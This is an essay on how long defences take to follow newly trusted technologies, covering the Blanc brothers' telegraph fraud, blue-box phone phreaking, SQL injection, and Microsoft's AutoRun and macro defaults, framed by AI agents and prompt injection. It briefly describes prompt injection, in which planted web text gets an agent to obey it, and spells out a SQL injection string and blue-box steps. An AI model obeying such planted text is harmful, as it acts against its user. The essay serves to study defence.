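# How long defensive norms take to catch up with newly trusted technologies

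## What the lag is and how it is measured

People usually start to trust a new means of communication or payment before they know how others can abuse it. They believe the number on the phone's screen, or pay an invoice because it came by email. Defences come later, as a new habit, a changed setting, a technical standard or a law. The adaptation lag is the time from the abuse to the defence. The latest example is the AI agent, a system that browses, sends email or pays on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant text in a web page, and the agent may obey it as if its user had written it (prompt injection).

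The French optical telegraph is an early example. It was a chain of towers topped with jointed arms, each tower within telescope range of the next. The first line, from Paris to Lille, opened in August 1794, according to *Télécommunications*, a teaching sheet from the Musée de La Poste. With a few exceptions, only the state could use the network. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) explains that the codes were secret, so neither the operators who copied the signals nor anyone who intercepted them could read them without the codebook. This kept the messages private but did not stop an operator from adding signals of his own.

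The Blanc brothers, who traded government bonds in Bordeaux, found this gap. Bruce Schneier's *1834* (2018) retells the story from Tom Standage. The brothers bribed a telegraph operator at Tours to insert a false character that showed which way the Paris market had moved, followed by the code's "backspace" sign. An accomplice outside Bordeaux read the character through a telescope before the clerk at the end of the line removed it from the official message as an error. The scheme came out only in 1836, when the Tours operator fell ill and told a friend who he hoped would succeed him. The court could not convict the brothers because no law covered what they had done. In 1837 the state gave itself a monopoly on such signalling and made unauthorized signalling punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 francs.

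The defence came 43 years after the first line opened, about three years after the first bribes in 1834, and one year after the discovery. The dates are in some dispute. Field puts the scandal in 1834 and says that in its aftermath the government shut a private line to Rouen that carried stock exchange prices. If he is right, one defensive step came almost at once.

### Terms and dates

A newly trusted channel is a technology whose messages or actions people have begun to accept without checking them separately. A defensive norm is a settled habit, product default, industry rule or law that makes the channel harder to abuse. The norm must be settled because a rule can exist for years without being followed. *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (Our World in Data, 2025) recounts that Britain had speed limits from the early 1900s, but hardly any driver kept to them, so the government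 abolished them in 1930. Dating the defence from the first speed limit would place it about three decades too early.

The adaptation lag is the time from the first documented abuse to a given defensive step, so one episode has several lags, one for each step. The vulnerability window is the period in which abuse is practical and no effective defence is in general use. It can open before anyone has recorded an attack and stays open after someone has invented a defence if few people use it.

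Eight dates describe an episode. The years in the right-hand column belong to an invented payment app.

| Date | What it marks | Invented app |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The intended users can start using the channel | 2000 |
| First documented abuse | Someone records a real attack, with a date | 2003 |
| Wide adoption | Most of the intended users rely on it | 2006 |
| Mass abuse | Attacks become routine, often because someone has automated them | 2009 |
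| Public recognition | Newspapers, regulators or courts treat the abuse as a known problem | 2010 |
| First working defence | A measure exists that stops the attack for those who use it | 2012 |
| Defence made default or compulsory | Users get the protection without asking for it | 2017 |
| Measured fall in abuse | Attacks or losses go down and stay down | 2020 |

The company behind the app could show that it reacted quickly by counting from the mass abuse of 2009 to the working defence of 2012, which gives 3 years. A consumer group could count from the launch in 2000 to the fall in losses in 2020 and get 20. Both figures are correct, but they measure different intervals. Counting from the first documented abuse in 2003 gives 9 years to a working defence, 14 to a compulsory one in 2017 and 17 to the fall in losses. The 14-year figure is the closest to the vulnerability window, though the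 window may have opened in 2000 if the attack would have worked at launch and nobody had thought of it.

The first documented abuse is in some ways a better starting point than launch or mass abuse. Counting from launch adds years in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong (forty of them for the telegraph), and "mass" abuse depends on where one sets the threshold. But the date of the first documented abuse depends on who was keeping records. If the operator at Tours had stayed healthy, the Blancs' scheme might have entered the record later or never, and any earlier cheating that nobody caught has left no trace. When the first record comes late, the lag looks shorter than it was. The effect can be large. For roads, UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* puts the first reputed car crash in 1771, while British figures for accidents and deaths start in 1926, so the choice of starting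 point changes the measured lag by about a century and a half.

The end date is also hard to fix, because total abuse and the rate of abuse can start falling at different times. British road deaths reached their post-war peak in 1966. The record was 9,169 deaths in 1940, and the wartime blackout explains much of that. Between 1950 and 1966, deaths rose by just over half but miles driven more than doubled, so the risk per mile was already falling, as Our World in Data points out. The improvement therefore dates from 1966 if measured by total deaths, but from the 1950s or earlier if measured by deaths per mile. Fraud can likewise be measured by total losses or by losses per payment.

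The last row is empty for some episodes. If the abuse has not fallen yet, the case gives only a minimum duration (statisticians call such a case right-censored). The telegraph's last row will stay empty because France had abandoned the towers by 1855, and it is hard to know whether the 1837 law deterred anyone from bribing an operator.

### Detection, habits and rules

A single figure for "the response" also combines detection, user behaviour, and platform or legal rules, which change at different speeds. Detection means discovering the abuse or being able to tell a bad message from a good one. User behaviour changes when people take precautions, such as ringing back on a number they already know. Platform or legal rules determine what a product permits or what the law punishes. Rules can take years to agree on, but an enforced rule or a default setting also covers people who have never heard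 of the problem.

Drink-driving in Britain shows all three (dates from Our World in Data). Before 1967 it was an offence to drive while too drunk to control the car properly, but police had trouble proving it in court. The 1967 law set a measurable blood alcohol limit, and police got breathalysers, so the rule and the means of detection improved together. Habits took longer to change. Surveys from the late 1970s suggest that more than half of male drivers were still drinking and driving every week, though that figure probably includes people who had had a single drink. Today over 90% of Britons call drink-driving unacceptable, and deaths in drink-drive incidents have fallen from 1,640 in 1967 to around 300 a year. Advertising campaigns seem to have helped mainly where the police were also enforcing the law; on their own, they have a mixed and often unimpressive record.

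So the lag ended in 1967 if measured to a workable rule, but at least a decade later if measured to a changed habit. Other episodes can be quite different. With the telegraph, detection took about two years and the law took one more. Users' behaviour was hardly a factor, because the ministries received correct messages throughout and had no reason to act differently.

### Software flaws: a fix that few people install

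The best early measurements of the gap between having a defence and using it come from computer security. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) tracked three software flaws through the CERT Coordination Center's records of reported break-ins from 1996 to 1999. It divided the life of a flaw into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people carry out the attack) and death.

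The data contradicted the researchers' expectation that break-ins would climb until the vendor released a patch and then decline. One of the flaws they studied was in phf, a small program that let visitors to a website search a staff directory. Jennifer Myers published the details on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had told administrators how to correct it. The first attack script appeared in June. Break-ins rose sharply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998.

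The other two cases followed a similar pattern. A flaw in IMAP, a system for reading email on a server, became public on 2 March 1997 in a message that already contained a fix, and the first script to exploit it appeared on 1 May. A flaw in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, became public in April 1998, and attackers had automated its exploitation about two months later. They kept exploiting it for about six months, compared with a year or more for the IMAP flaw and the first case. Arbaugh and colleagues attributed the difference to closer management of machines that the whole internet relies on, but still thought six months was far too long.

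In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before the attacked sites reported intrusions. In the table's terms, a working defence existed before the mass abuse began, but the window stayed open because administrators had not installed it. Earlier that year, Schneier had also treated the window as closed only once the patch is installed, in an essay that Linux Today excerpted as *Closing the Window of Exposure*.

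The same group then looked for a formula. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that one equation fitted all three flaws:

$$C = I + S\sqrt{M}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of incidents reported so far, $M$ is the time since the attacks began, and $I$ and $S$ are constants fitted to each flaw. If $I$ is close to zero, the total doubles when $M$ quadruples. Under this formula, new incidents become rarer but never stop, so anyone setting an end date has to choose a cut-off.

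These durations rest on voluntary reports to CERT, and Arbaugh and colleagues note that attackers and administrators both lose interest in an old flaw, which lowers the number of reported incidents whether or not anyone is safer. They also picked the three flaws with the most incidents, so the figures describe bad cases and probably not typical ones. A flaw can also "die" in their model because attackers have moved on to a newer one. A study that follows one flaw at a time will tend to record this shift, called displacement, as an improvement.

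The study's larger limitation is that it covers only flaws that had a patch. A caller who pretends to be from the bank exploits what the customer believes, which nobody can patch. The study therefore offers little evidence about such cases, or about how long a law takes.

### Adaptation as a social process

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take a wider view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, with the capability and its spread held fixed. They group adaptive measures by where each one interrupts the harm. In their example, a criminal sends targeted fraudulent emails to steal a company's secrets. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and flag suspicious messages (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy).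 Society as a whole has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work, and they call its capacity to do this resilience.

The paper cites the rise and fall of pedestrian road collisions in the United Kingdom as evidence that societies adapt, and attributes the fall to speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians. The example is only a few lines long and has no dates. The closest the paper comes to giving a duration is a remark that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm.

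The road example is less comforting with dates attached. A 30 mph limit returned to built-up areas in 1934, but about 1,600 pedestrians a year were still dying in 1990, according to Our World in Data. Speed limits of 20 mph around schools came in the late 1990s. The government's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* gives 409 pedestrian deaths for 2024, and the trade magazine Highways gives 364 for 2025. The trend in the government's factsheet starts in 2004, so it omits the rise and the earlier part of the fall.

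Roads are also an imperfect guide to fraud, because collisions are mostly accidents, whereas a fraudster who finds one route closed has good reason to try another. The framework of Bernardi and colleagues covers deliberate misuse, but it includes no way to estimate how long adaptation takes when attackers are adapting too.

Later work has mostly tried to measure the capacity to adapt. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) does so for whole societies, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to companies and AI agents. A high score on either would be good news, but it could not be converted into a lag in years. There is also little experience to calibrate such scores against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts at resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

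Time does appear in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which compares two intervals:

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

The left side is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use, and the right side is the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Safeguards may still work when the inequality holds, according to the paper, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a developer can postpone a release. But a three-year lag matters more in a channel that changes quickly. The French telegraph's basic design changed only modestly in six decades, so the law of 1837 still applied to much the same machine that the Blancs had abused. If a defence for an AI agent takes three years to arrive, the agent may have been replaced several times by then.

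## Repairing the design: telephone tones and SQL injection

The operator at Tours could hide the Blancs' signal because the telegraph's "backspace" sign travelled over the same towers as the message it corrected. Engineers call sending commands through the same channel as ordinary content in-band control. The design saves money because one line carries both, but anyone who can put content into the channel can also try to put in commands. The American telephone network had this weakness from the 1940s, and websites that run on databases have had it since the 1990s. In both cases, the known cure of keeping commands and content apart took decades to spread. The cost of replacing installed systems explains the delay fairly well for the telephone network but poorly for websites.

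### The 2600 Hz tone

Long-distance calls ran over trunks, the circuits between one exchange and another. Exchanges had once signalled to each other by switching a direct current on and off, but newer long-distance equipment could not carry direct current, as Ritchie and Menard explain in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978). So engineers at the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephones, used audible tones. An idle trunk carried a steady tone of 2600 Hz, a high whistle. To take the trunk for a call, an exchange stopped the tone. When the caller hung up, the exchange started it again, and the equipment at the other end freed the line. Six other tones, sounded two at a time, carried the telephone number. (Six tones make fifteen pairs, enough for the ten digits and a few control signals.)

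A caller could make the same sounds with a small electronic device, the blue box. Flory (1990), in *The great blue box phone frauds*, describes how it worked:

1. The caller dialled a number that cost little or nothing, such as directory assistance, and the local exchange connected him to a trunk.
2. He played 2600 Hz into the mouthpiece. The equipment at the far end responded as if he had hung up, and waited for a new call.
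3. The local exchange ignored the tone. It relied on the current in the caller's own line, which showed that his phone was still off the hook, so it kept him connected.
4. He played the tones for the number he really wanted, and the far exchange put the call through.

Telephone calls were billed from records made on the caller's side of the trunk. *Automatic Message Accounting*, a supplement to Phil Lapsley's history of telephone hacking, *Exploding the Phone*, explains that the billing machine punched three entries on paper tape for a typical call: when it started (with the number dialled), when somebody answered and when it ended. The tape of a blue-box call therefore showed a call to directory assistance. Long-distance calls were expensive enough to make the saving worthwhile. In the mid-1950s, a ten-minute call from Miami to Denver cost $5.90, or about $48 after inflation, according to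 Lapsley's figures in Washington State Magazine.

Bell's engineers had published the details themselves. *Some Historical Documents*, on the website History of Phone Phreaking, traces the first public description of the two-tone code to 1949. Articles in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1954 and 1960 together listed the frequencies that controlled calls and billing, according to the Computer History Museum's *Telephone "Blue Box"*.

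According to *Phreaking out ma bell* (Lapsley, 2013), Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student in Washington State, found the November 1960 issue in his university library less than a week after it came out. Within weeks he had built a device that produced the 2600 Hz tone. Over the following months he built a better one, in a blue metal box, that also played the digits. Police arrested him the next summer. Prosecutors first charged him with bookmaking, perhaps because horses came up so often in a friend's calls, according to Washington State Magazine. They then reduced the charge to a misdemeanour. The judge, who remembered making fake nickels out of ice to cheat pay phones, gave him a suspended sentence.

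Keeping the frequencies secret would probably have delayed phone phreaking only a little. Lapsley dates the first known "phone phreak" to the mid-1950s, before the 1960 article, and anyone on a long-distance line could hear the tones. Some callers had already found by accident that whistling at the right pitch cut them off. In Ron Rosenbaum's *Esquire* article of October 1971, which Slate republished as *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a man called Gilbertson nevertheless blames the publications. He says that he needed about twelve hours to build a working box after finding the frequencies in a technical journal.

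### Catching callers one at a time

AT&T first tried to detect the fraud and measure it. In *Fun with Dick and Jane* (1978), an article in AT&T's own magazine, Gum and Oxford write that the first blue box was found in 1961 and that Bell Laboratories then developed automatic units to test trunks for signs of fraud and find out how common it was. The early results led to several prosecutions, many of people associated with organised crime. Exploding the Phone's *News, Updates, and Events* reports that a project called Greenstar, apparently part of this effort, tapped some 33 million telephone calls. Gum and Oxford assured their readers that privacy was "a prime consideration" and that machines did the scanning, but they did not mention how many calls the machines had scanned.

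The hobby reached a mass audience in October 1971. Besides the *Esquire* piece, newspapers carried Orth's *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not*, which explained in plain terms that the control signals traveled over the same circuit as people's voices. In January 1976 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that blue boxes had spread to the wealthy.

By then the company had several ways to catch users. Directory assistance deliberately sent no signal that a call had been answered, so a billing record showing an answer meant that someone had probably diverted the call. Computers could list these calls, along with suspiciously long calls to toll-free numbers, and investigators could then put a tone detector on the caller's line. The company could also install a filter on a line to block the tone. One computerised billing system, introduced in 1974, included some fraud detection. In 1976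 police arrested 160 people for using such devices, and courts convicted 144 of them. By 1978, it was illegal even to possess one in 35 states, and federal law allowed up to five years in prison for wire fraud.

These measures raised the risk for the caller but didn't fix the weakness, so someone with a new box and an unwatched line could still make free calls. In an interview with Margy Friedl for the same issue of the magazine, a well-known phreak said that the company already had equipment that could stop 95 to 98 per cent of blue boxes at the source, for much less than it was spending on security staff. He offered no evidence and had reasons to make the company look foolish. But if he was even roughly right, AT&T could have stopped most blue boxes years before it replaced the network.

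The known losses were small. Gum and Oxford put all toll fraud in 1977 at about $27 million, including false credit card numbers and calls charged to strangers. Provable losses from electronic devices were about $1 million a year, though they thought the real total might be many times greater. In the interview *What today's hackers owe phone phreaks*, Lapsley said AT&T measured the fraud to judge whether a billion-dollar repair of the network was worth it. At $1 million a year, the repair would have taken a thousand years to pay for itself, and at twenty times that, it would still have taken fifty. But $1 million may overstate the loss, because a free call on an idle trunk at night cost AT&T very little unless the caller would otherwise have paid for it.

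### A second channel

The lasting repair moved the commands to a channel callers could not reach. The idea was much older than the blue box. Dahlbom and Ryan, writing in the same 1978 issue as Ritchie and Menard, describe a system that went on commercial trial in 1922 and carried the signals for 30 trunks over one telegraph circuit. It served 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia and stayed in use through the 1940s. Few other routes had enough trunks to justify the system, and its mechanical parts were expensive to maintain.

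According to Flory, the company rejected a separate channel for the whole network in the 1950s as too costly and difficult. Ritchie and Menard write that the objection lasted because the tones suited the electromechanical switches of the time and the equipment represented a "very large investment in existing plant." The case for a separate channel grew stronger in the early 1960s, when engineers realised that computer-controlled exchanges would eventually take over and would need to send each other far more information than tones could carry. An international committee approved a specification in 1968, and companies in several countries tested it. The American version, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), went into service in May 1976 between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago.

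With CCIS, the exchanges' computers sent each other short digital messages over data links. Each message identified a trunk by number and specified what to do with it, so a tone on the trunk could no longer control it. Under the old system, tones that got through had also shown that the voice path was working. But a CCIS exchange could set up a call on a dead line, so the designers added a test in which one exchange sent a tone down the voice path and checked that it came back.

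Fraud was a minor reason for the change. Ritchie and Menard group the old system's faults under four headings: slow speed, limited signals, susceptibility to interference, and cost. They mention fraud in half a sentence under interference and spend far more space on speed. Setting up a call over several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds, and CCIS would cut that to about two where the local exchanges had it too. It also removed the need for tone equipment at both ends of every trunk and let the company sell new services.

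The replacement then took another thirty years to finish. Converting the main type of long-distance switch required "significant changes and additions" (Crawford, Funk and colleagues, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, 1978). Ritchie and Menard expected about 80 per cent of the trunks between long-distance exchanges to have CCIS by 1985. AT&T's internal manual, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), stated that CCIS reduced blue-box fraud but that only an all-CCIS network could eliminate it. Phreaks could look for routes that still used tones, so 80 per cent coverage would not necessarily have cut fraud by 80 per cent.

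Signaling System 7 (SS7), a more capable system of the same kind, later replaced CCIS. The last tone-controlled trunks in the continental United States served Wawina, Minnesota, whose telephone company had fewer than 40 customers. The company replaced the trunks on 15 June 2006, according to Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds*. The change is less complete outside North America, where an international relative of the tone system is still in widespread use, according to Telephone World's *Telephone signaling system technologies*.

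### When typed text becomes a command

Websites repeated the mistake in writing. Many sites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose that a public library lets visitors search its catalogue by author. A visitor types Austen, and the site's program pastes the name between two quotation marks to make a command:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
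```

The database returns the titles of Austen's books. Another visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The program pastes that in too:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It now looks for books whose author is x, or for which the letter a equals the letter a. The second condition is always true, so it lists every book. This technique, called SQL injection, does no harm in a public catalogue, but used on a shop's customer records it could list every customer. The same flaw also causes an error when a visitor types O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name after the O.

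A parameterised query keeps the two apart. The programmer writes the command once, with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The program passes this command and the visitor's text to the database as separate items. The database works out the command's structure from the first item alone and uses the second only as a value to look up. If the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database searches for an author with that name and finds nobody. As David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), the database can never treat the visitor's text as an instruction. The article argues that language models have no equivalent cure. Even in SQL, a placeholder can stand for a value such as a name or a date, but generally not for the name of a table or column, so a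 programmer who lets visitors choose the column still has to check their choice against a list of allowed names.

### From a hacker magazine to the OWASP list

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by the pseudonymous rain.forest.puppy, said that every piece of software now had to be "web-enabled" and that most of the flaws it described had not been public before. The following year, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, warned that if a program failed to quote special characters correctly, an attacker might interfere with its database query.

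By February 2000, Rain.forest.puppy had broken into the discussion forum of Packetstorm, a computer security website, and published an account of how he did it. Readers of the Bugtraq security mailing list then discussed whether the technique would work on their own systems. One wrote that he had never managed to add a second command to a query in MySQL, a popular free database. Rain.forest.puppy agreed in a reply on 8 February, but added that "the whole world does not use MySQL." MySQL users had less reason to relax than this exchange suggests, because the catalogue trick changes the meaning of the first command and doesn't need a second.

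The fix already existed. Java's standard database interface had included prepared statements, the usual form of parameterised query, since 1997, the year before the *Phrack* article. Prepared statements also offered speed, because a database can prepare a command once and run it many times with different values. A programmer could therefore know the feature well and still think of it as a way to make busy sites faster.

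Many programmers of small websites used PHP, a language popular with beginners, and PHP's standard interface to MySQL had no prepared statements until version 5 in 2004. PHP did have a setting called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every quotation mark a visitor typed so that the database would treat the mark as text. PHP's developers had introduced it mainly as a convenience. It protected some beginners, but different databases need special characters escaped in different ways, and the setting put stray backslashes into ordinary text, so that O'Brien could appear on a page as O\'Brien. The developers advised against it in 2009 and removed it in 2012. Like the telephone company's filters, magic quotes were an attempt to neutralise commands inside the content, and they left commands and content in the same channel.

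Attacks meanwhile became routine. In 2002 a researcher found that anyone with the right web address could have downloaded more than 200,000 customers' names and card numbers from the clothing company Guess. David C puts the peak at around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. He attributes the later decline to better defaults and approaches, which followed a decade of break-ins and data leaks. One such default came with web frameworks, toolkits that write SQL for the programmer and usually use parameters. They protect even programmers who have never heard of the attack, unless they bypass the framework and write a command by hand.

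David C says that SQL injection is now rare in websites, but published rankings only partly support this. OWASP, a nonprofit that periodically ranks the main security risks to web applications, put injection first in 2013, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Its injection category also includes attacks on systems other than databases, and a risk can fall in the ranking because others have grown. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranked SQL injection second in 2025, one place higher than the year before.

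Vulnerability figures are also mixed. Aikido's *The state of SQL injections*, from a company that sells security software, reports that SQL injection's share of the flaws found in open-source projects fell by 14 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but Aikido expected the number of such flaws to rise from 2,264 to more than 2,400 over the same period. As with road deaths and miles driven, the total can grow while the rate falls, because there is more software and more people are looking for flaws in it. None of these figures measures successful attacks on websites, the subject of David C's claim. The decline is probably real for websites, but the evidence for it is more his professional judgement than a measured series.

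### Was it the cost?

The table measures each step from the first documented abuse: 1961 for the telephone, when the first blue box was found, and 2000 for SQL injection. Counting from Lapsley's first known phreak would add about five years to the telephone figures.

| Step | Telephone tones | Lag in years | SQL injection | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation first available | 1922 | −39 | 1997 or earlier | −3 or less |
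| Separation reaches the exposed systems | 1976 (CCIS) | 15 | 2004 (PHP with MySQL) | 4 |
| Separation becomes usual | About 1985 (forecast) | 24 | During the 2010s | 10 to 20 |
| Replacement complete | 2006 (continental US) | 45 | Not by the end of 2026 | More than 26 |

Bell knew how to fix the telephone network, since it had a separate channel in service decades before the first blue box. Cost explains much of the delay. Waiting made commercial sense because the installed equipment was worth billions of dollars by Orth's account, the provable fraud came to about a million dollars a year, and a replacement was on its way for other reasons.

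But old equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because engineers were still specifying new systems with the same flaw. In 1964, three years after the first blue box was found, the international committee completed its work on System No. 5, which sent commands as tones of 2400 and 2600 Hz in the same band as the caller's voice. By 1978 it was in use on all the undersea telephone cables. Dahlbom and Ryan list members' main reservations about the design at the time, such as slow signalling and delays after dialling, but they don't list fraud. The computers that would make a separate channel economical were not ready, which is a better reason for keeping the flaw than the price of old switches. Still, the committee seems to have given little weight to a weakness that an undergraduate had already exploited.

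Pride may have played a part too. According to an RSA Conference website review of Lapsley's book, Bell Laboratories had created the network and did not want to admit how vulnerable it was. This is hard to test against the 1978 articles, because their authors worked for the Bell System and were introducing its new product. They had little reason to discuss embarrassment and some reason to present the timing as sound engineering.

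Cost explains much less of the delay in fixing SQL injection. Rewriting an old site with thousands of queries could be expensive, and some owners surely put it off for that reason. But a programmer writing a site from scratch in 2006 had no old code to replace and could have used a parameterised query for about the same effort as a vulnerable one. By David C's account, few sites were protected even by 2010. In March 2024, after attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA complained that manufacturers were still building the flaw into software two decades after the remedy was documented.

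Ignorance therefore explains much of the delay on websites, though not among specialists. Readers of Bugtraq knew about the problem in 2000, but a beginner copying an example from a PHP tutorial often did not, and the vulnerable code showed no fault until somebody typed an apostrophe. AT&T could decide once for most of the long-distance network, and when it finally did, it planned to convert four-fifths of the trunks in nine years. No single body could do the same for the web. Each site's owner had to learn of the problem or happen to choose tools that already prevented it.

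## Changing the default: AutoRun, Office macros and Zoom

Microsoft and Zoom control the default settings of their own products, so either company can introduce a secure default, meaning a protective setting that applies unless the user turns it off, on its own. Zoom changed its defaults about two weeks after the press began reporting that strangers were breaking into meetings. Microsoft took roughly ten years to change the default for AutoRun, a Windows feature that helped worms spread on USB sticks, and 27 years for macros, the small programs inside Office documents. The delays were not technical, since users could already put a password on a Zoom meeting, refuse to run a macro and, in theory, switch AutoRun off.

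### AutoRun

AutoRun started a program when someone put a CD into the computer. A small file on the disc, Autorun.inf, named the program, so a person who had bought a game or a printer didn't have to look for the installer. Windows also had a menu called AutoPlay, which offered choices such as viewing the photos on a disc or drive. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that AutoPlay also read Autorun.inf and could add an entry from it to the menu.

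This was fairly safe with factory-made CDs, because nobody could write to them afterwards. But Windows also read the file on USB sticks, and an infected computer could write to any stick plugged into it. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could add itself and its own Autorun.inf to the stick, and the next computer would offer to run the worm. Malicious programs had been doing this for more than a decade by June 2011, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*. That puts the first abuse in about 2001, though a round figure in a news story is weak evidence for a start date.

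The best-known of these worms was Conficker, which appeared in late 2008. Cohen's *Improvements to AutoPlay* shows the menu that appeared when someone plugged in an infected USB stick. It had two entries for opening the folder to view files. The first ran the worm, and the second, which belonged to Windows, opened the folder, so even a careful person could pick the wrong one. In a Microsoft study of business computers, malware that could spread through AutoRun made up 17.7 per cent of infections in the second half of 2008, more than any other category. Much of it could also spread in other ways, so Microsoft could not tell how many of those infections AutoRun caused.

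Turning AutoRun off did not always work. In January 2009 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, issued an alert titled *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, and Microsoft released a correction the next month. Administrators who had followed the instructions before the correction could still have had exposed machines.

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that AutoPlay in Windows 7, then close to release, would by default ignore Autorun.inf on USB sticks but still act on it on CDs and DVDs. Christopher (2009) wrote in *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* that the aim was to "adjust the balance between security and usability". Some USB sticks identify themselves as CD drives, and those also kept the old behaviour.

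Microsoft also promised the change for Windows XP and Vista, the versions most people had. Microsoft (2009) recorded the steps in a security advisory that it kept revising:

- On 25 August 2009 the update became available, but only to people who went to Microsoft's download site and found it.
- On 8 February 2011 Microsoft added it to its automatic update service.
- On 22 February 2011 it changed the delivery rules so that most computers would install the update without the user doing anything.

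The third step was necessary because Windows XP at first listed the automatic update as optional, as Sean (2011) pointed out a week after the February release in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog.

The effect was quick. By May 2011, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding 59 per cent fewer of these infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74 per cent fewer on Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). Some of that decline could have begun before the update, but Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) uses January 2011, the month before the release, as its baseline and reports a 62 per cent fall on the latest version of XP. If infections had already been dropping steadily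 in 2010, the fall since January should have been clearly smaller than the fall from the 2010 rate. The two were about the same size, so the update probably caused most of the decline.

Much AutoRun abuse continued despite the decline. According to Microsoft (2011), more than a third of malware in the first half of 2011 still spread by abusing AutoRun, although that period includes the weeks before the update. Microsoft's before-and-after figures also cover only malware that used AutoRun, so they would not count attacks by criminals who switched from USB sticks to sending other malware by email.

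Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained why Microsoft waited 22 months after announcing the change. AutoRun was a deliberate, documented feature with legitimate uses, so Microsoft did not count it as a vulnerability or call the change a security update. Its partners, who sold devices that relied on AutoRun, were also concerned about losing it, and some used the wait to redesign their products to pose as CD drives. Shostack defended exempting CDs and DVDs from the change, saying that Microsoft had not seen attackers use them in practice. Almost two years earlier, an anonymous reader of Cohen's post had named three malware families that used them.

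Microsoft counted 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after the update than in the three months before it, according to The Register. At that rate, the 17 months in which people had to find the update themselves would have led to more than seven million extra infections. This is a rough figure, since it assumes that the update would have prevented as many infections a month in 2009 as it did in 2011. But the worst month on record, with about 1.8 million infections, was June 2010, when the finished update had been available on the download site for ten months.

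### Office macros

A macro is a program that automates a repeated task, such as laying out a monthly sales report. It is stored inside a document, so anyone who sends the document also sends the program. In 1995 a virus called Concept spread through Microsoft Word this way. When someone opened an infected document, the macro copied itself into Word's standard template, and from there into other documents that the person saved.

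Microsoft first responded by warning users. Before opening a document that contained macros, Word 97 asked users whether to enable them. The warning did not stop Melissa, a macro virus that in March 1999 emailed itself to the first 50 addresses in each victim's address book. Office 2000 added low, medium and high security levels, the last of which blocked macros without a trusted digital signature. Later versions disabled macros when opening documents and showed a bar with a button to enable them.

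Attackers learned to write documents that typically told the reader which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it, and gave a believable reason for pressing it, according to Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security*. Vumetric's *Microsoft rolls back default macro blocks in Office without telling anyone* (2022) reports that in 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a tool to control where macros could run. Administrators could now block macros in all files from outside the company, but this setting was off by default, as Sophos' *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes.

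Office's default was technically secure before 2022, since macros stayed off until the user turned them on. But turning them on took one click, and users decided whether to click while reading a page the attacker had written. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about software flaws, explained the problem more bluntly in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, saying that users have always clicked through warnings.

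In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the warning-bar button that let users enable macros in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes how the block works. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive by download or as email attachments, and Office blocks macros in documents with this label. To run them, a user must open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". Companies can exempt their own macros by signing them or by keeping the files in a folder they have designated as trusted.

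The change began reaching users of a preview version on 12 April 2022. On 6 July Microsoft withdrew it from the Current Channel, the first regular release version. Graham Cluley's *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default* (2022) quotes a notice saying the withdrawal was "based on feedback". At least one customer had noticed that the block was missing before Microsoft explained why. Two weeks later the company announced that it was resuming the change and mentioned clearer instructions for cases such as files on a shared network drive (quoted in Sophos, 2022). The block began reaching the Current Channel again on 27 July and arrived in the slowest business version on 10 January 2023. Microsoft Project, a planning program, got it only in August 2024, and Office on a Mac is not covered.

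### Where the attackers went

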